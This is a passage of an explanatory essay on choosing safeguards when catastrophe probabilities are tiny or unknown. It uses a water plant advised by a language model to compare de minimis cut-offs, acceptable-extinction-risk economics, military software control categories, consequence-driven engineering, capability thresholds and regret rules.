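A cut-off is practical, but anyone can get below it by dividing a risk into smaller pieces. If the water plant ignores probabilities below 1 in a million, it can ignore error B in each recommendation, where the chance is 1 in 10 million. Yet the chance of at least one such error in a year is 1 in 1,000 at one plant and 63% across 1,000 plants. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, acknowledges that attempts to build cut-offs into decision theory have run into well-known difficulties, and proposes judging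 a risk by how abnormal the event would be as well as by its probability.

The other remedy is to bound utility, so that beyond some point making an outcome vastly larger hardly makes it better or worse. This prevents fanaticism, but the decision can then depend heavily on where the bound is set, as it does in economic models of AI.

### How much extinction risk is worth taking for growth?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how great a chance of human extinction a well-meaning planner should accept in exchange for AI that can do all economically valuable work. Without such AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. With it, consumption grows much faster, perhaps by 30% a year, but there is a chance p that everyone dies immediately. The planner compares total utility over all future years, giving less weight to later ones, and is indifferent when:

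(1 − p) × welfare with AI = welfare without AI

This is plain expected utility, with no added weight for catastrophe. The result depends mostly on risk aversion, θ, which is the same quantity as η in Weitzman's theorem. Utility from consumption C is:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C. Utility can grow without limit if θ is 1 or less, but has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1) if θ is above 1. C is scaled so that a person at bare subsistence consumes 1 and has a utility of zero, the same as being dead.

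The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If average consumption were 47,000 dollars a year, a person could survive on one dollar a year. This assumption matters a great deal. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with today's consumption at 100 times subsistence, keeping growth at 30% and discounting future years at 3% a year:

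| Risk aversion θ | Highest acceptable extinction risk, as published | With subsistence at 1% of today's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The first row shows fanaticism in favour of the gamble. When θ is 0.7, the value of growth rises faster than discounting reduces it, so the expected benefit is infinite and the planner accepts even a 99.9% chance of extinction.

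With θ at 1.5, utility cannot exceed 2, and people consuming 47,000 times subsistence already have 1.99. Unlimited wealth could therefore improve their lives by only about half a percent, so it makes no sense to risk much more than that to get it. Even raising growth with AI from 5% to 40% a year increases the acceptable risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%. If people today instead consume 100 times subsistence, their utility is 1.8, so they have far more to gain and a larger gamble is worthwhile.

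Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find values in that range. But they use the same number for both how willing people are to accept uneven consumption over time and how willing humanity is to gamble with its existence. They call this uncharted territory and advise caution about the results. They also accept that the planner would tolerate more risk if AI reduced other causes of death by curing diseases.

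The discount rate also matters a lot. With θ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would accept AI that was *certain* to cause extinction, as long as extinction came at least 196 years later. At that rate, welfare so far in the future counts for less than 0.3% of welfare today. With a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner would require a delay of about 3,600 years.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. Even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure assumes the whole risk can be removed, which nobody knows how to do. The right budget also depends on how much risk each extra dollar would remove, which the model does not estimate.

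## What can be used when the likelihood is unknown?

Giving catastrophes extra weight still requires a probability to multiply. Suppose the water plant's operators drop the "once in 1,000 years" estimate because they don't know how often error B will happen. They still have to decide what the model may do, how thoroughly to check it and whether to buy a shut-off valve. Engineers and regulators have several ways to make such decisions without a likelihood, or with only a rough one.

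### How much control the software has

The American armed forces don't rely on failure rates for software. According to the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), an analyst can't use historical data to estimate how likely a software function is to fail, because software is generally specific to one application. The standard's main risk matrix combines severity with probability. For software, a second table replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous equipment, an approach that Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, call unique to this standard. The analyst follows four steps:

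1. Rate how severe an accident could be. One that could kill somebody or cost at least 10 million dollars is "catastrophic". One that would cost less than 100,000 dollars and injure nobody badly enough to miss a day's work is "negligible".
2. Assign the software to one of five control categories.
3. Look up the two ratings in the table to find a criticality index from 1 to 5.
4. Carry out the checks that the index requires. Index 4 requires safety tests. Index 3 requires in-depth tests and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of its design, and index 1 adds its code.

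At the water plant, error B is catastrophic and error A is negligible:

| Control category | Example at the water plant | Index for error A | Index for error B | Risk from B if the plant skips the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The model sets the dose and nothing can stop it in time | 4 | 1 | high |
| Semi-autonomous | The model sets the dose, but an independent valve has time to stop the water | 4 | 1 | high |
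| Redundant fault tolerant | An operator must confirm each dose, and several independent safeguards back up the operator | 4 | 2 | serious |
| Influential | The operator considers the model's advice but doesn't need it to prevent an accident | 4 | 3 | medium |
| No safety impact | The model only drafts the annual report | 5 | 5 | none |

If the model affects safety at all, error B requires stricter checks than error A, and the analyst doesn't need to know how often either happens. If the plant hasn't done the checks, a manager must pay for them or formally accept the risk level in the last column. Ignorance about a model that controls the dose therefore counts as a high risk, so the plant has a reason to investigate.

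If the operators rely on the model to warn them of unsafe water, a missed warning lets the accident happen. The model is then semi-autonomous rather than "influential", even if it is called an adviser. Error B therefore gets index 1, the same as if the model controlled the dose itself.

The required checks suit ordinary programs better than language models. Reading a language model's code reveals little about what it will recommend, because its behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training. Military engineers know about this gap. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the cover letter of a 2021 draft revision, which called the standard's guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft's criticality index for AI was still unfinished.

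Progress since then has been slow. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps of all kinds in the standard, and that the department had not yet decided whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. The latest version listed in GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) is a September 2023 amendment that dealt with harm to civilians. Meanwhile, the department has developed a course for its engineers that combines the existing standard with separate guidance on machine learning (DeLuca and Vega, *Workforce Development*, 2024).

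The US Army's aviation and missile safety office is adapting its rules. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, presents a scale of AI control that runs from assisting a person to making decisions that nobody can override, and expects systems at every level except the last. She also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding ways each control action could be unsafe. At the water plant, the model could fail to recommend more chlorine during a flood, recommend more when that would do harm, recommend it too late, or keep a high dose going for too long. The analysis helps the plant list possible accidents, including those in which no component has failed, without assigning them probabilities.

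Guidance for civilian infrastructure is firmer. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly by American, Australian and other security agencies, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in systems that control physical equipment. It notes that operators typically use simpler predictive models close to the machinery and language models in the business network. It recommends limiting what AI can control without a human in the loop and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. A waterworks that followed this advice would not let a language model set chlorine doses by itself, whatever the model's failure rate.

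The best objection to relying on the degree of control is that the category describes how the plant is supposed to work. If the operator approves every dose without looking, the model is in control even though it is officially an adviser. CISA warns that staff may come to rely on AI too much and lose the skills to run equipment manually. A good model makes this worse because operators get almost no practice at rejecting dangerous recommendations. If one recommendation in 100,000 is dangerous, an operator who sees 10,000 a year will come across a dangerous one about once a decade.

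### Starting from the consequence

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method for infrastructure that leaves out the likelihood of a break-in altogether. It is called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), and its premise is that if a skilled and determined attacker targets a network, that network "can and will be penetrated". Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and has the necessary tools and engineers. The team then works through four phases:

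1. Define an unacceptable outcome, such as an outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. List events that would cause it, including ones that resemble past human errors, equipment failures and natural disasters. Remove those that nobody could bring about through a computer, and score the rest by severity.
2. Map the equipment, suppliers and procedures on which each of the worst events depends.
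3. Work out what an attacker would need to know and do.
4. Change the engineering or the process so that the event can't happen. If that is impossible, use the results of phase 3 to detect an attack early.

Suppose a normal chlorine dose at the water plant is 2 milligrams per litre, a dose of 50 would poison people, and the pump can deliver 100. If the plant replaces the pump with one that can't deliver more than 5, no wrong instruction to the pump can cause the overdose, whether it comes from an attacker, a tired operator or a model that misread a table. The plant can justify the new pump without estimating how often each source would send one. A smaller pump doesn't prevent the opposite mistake, too little chlorine, so the plant would also need a sensor and a valve that work without the control computer.

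The scoring in phase 1 is weaker than the engineering in phase 4. In an example for electricity companies, the team gives each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria and multiplies them by weights. The area affected, the duration and the breadth of the attack have a weight of 3, safety and confidence in the restored system have a weight of 2, and cost has a weight of 1. Freeman and colleagues score a real accident in which a power plant's control system lost power and its steam turbine ran without oil, which cost 42 million dollars:

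3×1 + 3×5 + 3×3 + 2×1 + 2×3 + 1×3 = 38 points out of 70, or 54%

This is arithmetic on an ordinal scale, and it has the same kind of faults as a risk matrix. An accident that killed 1,000 people but did not affect the power supply would score 2×5 = 10 points, or 14%. Giving safety a weight of 3 would raise this only to 15 points out of 75, or 20%. Freeman and colleagues present the criteria and weights as examples, and a waterworks would have to choose its own. But the highest safety score covers the loss of "one or multiple" lives, so no choice of weights could distinguish one death from 1,000.

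More seriously, the method can't rank two equally bad events when one is much more likely. Suppose a city could receive unsafe water if the model recommends one wrong dose, or if an attacker alters the pump, the sensor and the laboratory's results on the same day. Both events get the same score. If the plant can prevent only one, almost anyone would choose to prevent the wrong dose, because it requires only a single mistake. Phase 3 shows how many steps an attacker needs, which helps with this choice, but the number of steps is only a rough guide to likelihood.

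Peterson (2021), in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, thinks CCE is most valuable to organisations that are new to securing industrial equipment or want a documented procedure, and that those with mature programmes should focus directly on reducing consequences. For the water plant, that could mean buying the pump without completing the scoresheet.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers can't redesign every customer's equipment, but they can test what a model is able to do. Many have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood of a given harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should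 happen less than once in a billion flight-hours.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern harm itself, while capability is an imperfect proxy for it. Risk thresholds also let a developer compare different dangers in the same unit, and stop it from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results. But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold for decisions.

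Here is an invented example. A regulator accepts at most one AI-assisted poisoning of a city's water per 100 years in the whole country. Analysts expect 50 attempts a year, so the highest acceptable success rate per attempt is:

1/100 ÷ 50 = 1/5,000

Experts then estimate that attackers would succeed once in 20,000 attempts with a model that can solve medium-difficulty hacking tasks, and once in 2,000 with one that can solve hard tasks. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to solve hard tasks, which the developer can test for before release. But testing the model would not reveal that the number of attempts had been underestimated. If there are really 500 attempts a year, the highest acceptable success rate is 1 in 50,000, and a model that solves medium tasks is already too dangerous.

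Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that developers mostly considered whether a model's ability *could* cause great harm and ignored how likely the harm was. They thought this could make thresholds too strict, since attackers may not have access to the model and society may improve its defences. They also warned that a developer that has to stay below a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low risk estimates. This is one reason they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

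Capability thresholds have spread much faster than the risk thresholds that should support them. The EU's Code of Practice requires capability tiers for its four specified risks but no numerical limit on likelihood. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks could help connect the two kinds of threshold because they convert a benchmark score into expected harm, although most of their estimates came from simulated experts.

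The most important objection for infrastructure is that a threshold for the model can't reflect where people use it. The same model may write advertisements for one customer and recommend chlorine doses for another. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk also depends on other factors, such as the number of malicious users and how well society has prepared. They point out that the commitments 16 AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 allow thresholds based on a model's "deployment contexts" as well as its capabilities.

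When the hazard is an honest mistake, a capability threshold can rate the safer model as more dangerous. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous in an attacker's hands, but a model that reads tables better is less likely to recommend the wrong dose. An old, weak model below every threshold could therefore be the worst choice for a waterworks. The developer can't be expected to know what every customer lets the model do, but the waterworks knows what it allows. It could apply the military's control categories to its own use of the model, while the developer applies capability thresholds to what attackers might do with it.

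### Ranges and the strength of the evidence

Leaving out the likelihood ignores what the operators know about it. Suppose they are confident only that error B happens between once every 10,000 years and once every 10 years. If each occurrence costs 100 million dollars, the expected loss is between 10,000 dollars and 10 million dollars a year.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven argues that analysts should also state how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. Knowledge is weak if data are scarce or unreliable, if experts disagree, if the analysis needs crude assumptions, or if nobody understands the process well. At the water plant, the upper end of the range might come from 300,000 realistic tests that produced no dangerous dose. By the rule of three, those tests support a limit of once in 10 years, even if every dangerous recommendation reaches the taps. The lower end might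 be a guess by the supplier, in which case the manager has less reason to rely on it than on the upper end.

Stating the strength separately avoids the ambiguity of a one-word rating like Anthropic's "low". But the manager can't tell what to do from a label such as "weak". The label can't be multiplied by a loss, and it doesn't show how far outside the range the true rate might be.

The range is often more useful than it looks, because a decision may not depend on the exact rate. A safeguard that prevents every error B is worth its price, on average, if the rate is above this break-even point:

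break-even rate = yearly cost of the safeguard ÷ loss it prevents

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Break-even rate | Is it worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pump and mechanical dose limits | 4,000 dollars | 1 in 25,000 a year | yes, at every rate in the range |
| Independent sensor and valve | 60,000 dollars | about 1 in 1,700 a year | depends on the rate |
| Complete second treatment works | 12 million dollars | about 1 in 8 a year | no, at every rate in the range |

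The uncertainty matters only for safeguards that cost between $10,000 and $10 million a year. It doesn't affect the choice between two safeguards when one is both cheaper and more effective, since the plant should prefer that one whatever the likelihood is.

For the sensor and valve, more tests would probably be a waste of money. Showing that error B happens less than once in 1,700 years would take about 50 million tests without a failure. Even at one cent per test, that would cost $500,000, enough to pay for the sensor and valve for eight years.

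The plant can instead compare how badly each choice could turn out. Decision theorists call the gap between a choice and the best one available "regret". If the plant buys the valve and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, it spends 60,000 dollars to prevent an average loss of 10,000, so its regret is 50,000 dollars a year. If it doesn't buy the valve and the true rate is 1 in 10, its regret is 9.94 million. Most people would buy the valve on these figures. The choice is less obvious for a more expensive safeguard, because different rules set very different limits on what to pay:

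| Rule | Most the plant should pay per year | Rate at which that is the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the lowest rate | 10,000 dollars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Take the average, with each tenfold step in the range equally likely | about 1.4 million dollars | about 1 in 70 |
| Make the largest possible regret as small as possible | about 5 million dollars | about 1 in 20 |
| Assume the highest rate | 10 million dollars | 1 in 10 |

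The top of the range largely determines the last three limits. If the operators raised it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, the limits under the last two rules would double. A cautious rule therefore needs good evidence for the highest plausible rate, so the tests behind that figure are more valuable than any attempt to improve the supplier's guess.

### Do the probabilities come back unstated?

A common objection to methods that leave out probabilities is that their users still judge likelihood without stating it. People can imagine any number of catastrophes, and if likelihood played no part, each one would justify unlimited spending. Nobody spends that way, so the people who use these methods must be judging some catastrophes too unlikely to bother with.

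The military standard is good evidence for this. Its control table "is not an assessment of risk", but the result becomes a risk rating when a team skips the required checks. A catastrophic error in "influential" software is then rated as a medium risk. In the standard's main matrix, a catastrophic hazard is medium only if it is "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. If the water plant never checked its adviser, error B would get the same rating as a catastrophic hazard with odds that low, although nobody had estimated the error's likelihood.

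Stating an assumed likelihood explicitly doesn't always make it more accurate. A presentation from NDIA, an American defence industry association, quotes a handbook that requires engineers to assume software in a fault tree *always* fails unless they can support a lower figure. Under that assumption, if the operator and the valve each miss one dangerous dose in ten, as in the earlier example, the predicted result is that one recommendation in 100 will send unsafe water to the city, or 100 disasters a year. This estimate could help the plant see how much depends on the operator and the valve, but it would be useless for setting a budget.

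Others deliberately reintroduce likelihood. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, advises engineers to define how likely an AI function must be to succeed, although it does not ask them to do this for traditional code. An MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), proposes a new risk matrix that uses the effectiveness of safeguards "as a proxy for probability".

The regret rule is the clearest case because it appears to need no probabilities within the range. For a simple choice like the valve, it gives the same answer as assuming that every rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 is equally likely. The average rate is then about 1 in 20, so a manager who chose the rule to avoid assumptions about the rate would be acting as if error B happened about once every 20 years.

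The objection goes too far if it means every decision requires a probability estimate. To justify buying the 4,000-dollar pump, a plant needs to believe only that the rate is above 1 in 25,000 a year, and people who disagree about everything else may agree on that. Starting from the consequence doesn't lead to unlimited spending either, if an engineer can remove the hazard for a fixed price. Once the pump can't deliver a poisonous dose, the plant has no reason to spend more on preventing overdoses.

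A decision also doesn't show exactly what the decision-maker believes. If the plant's owner pays 60,000 dollars a year for the valve, the owner may think error B happens at least once in 1,700 years. But an owner who gives disasters twice the weight they have in an average would buy the valve even if they thought the error happened half that often, and another might buy it only because the law requires it.

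The break-even rate is still a useful check on any method that leaves out likelihood. After deciding, the team can divide the cost of each safeguard by the loss it prevents and ask whether anyone believes what the decision implies about the error rate. If the plant rejects the valve, someone should be willing to defend the claim that error B happens less than once in 1,700 years. The check fails when the loss has no limit, as with the consultant who warns of human extinction, because the break-even rate is then so low that nobody can rule it out. The plant can only ask the consultant to explain how a model that recommends chlorine doses would kill everyone, and it will have to judge likelihood to decide whether the explanation is credible.
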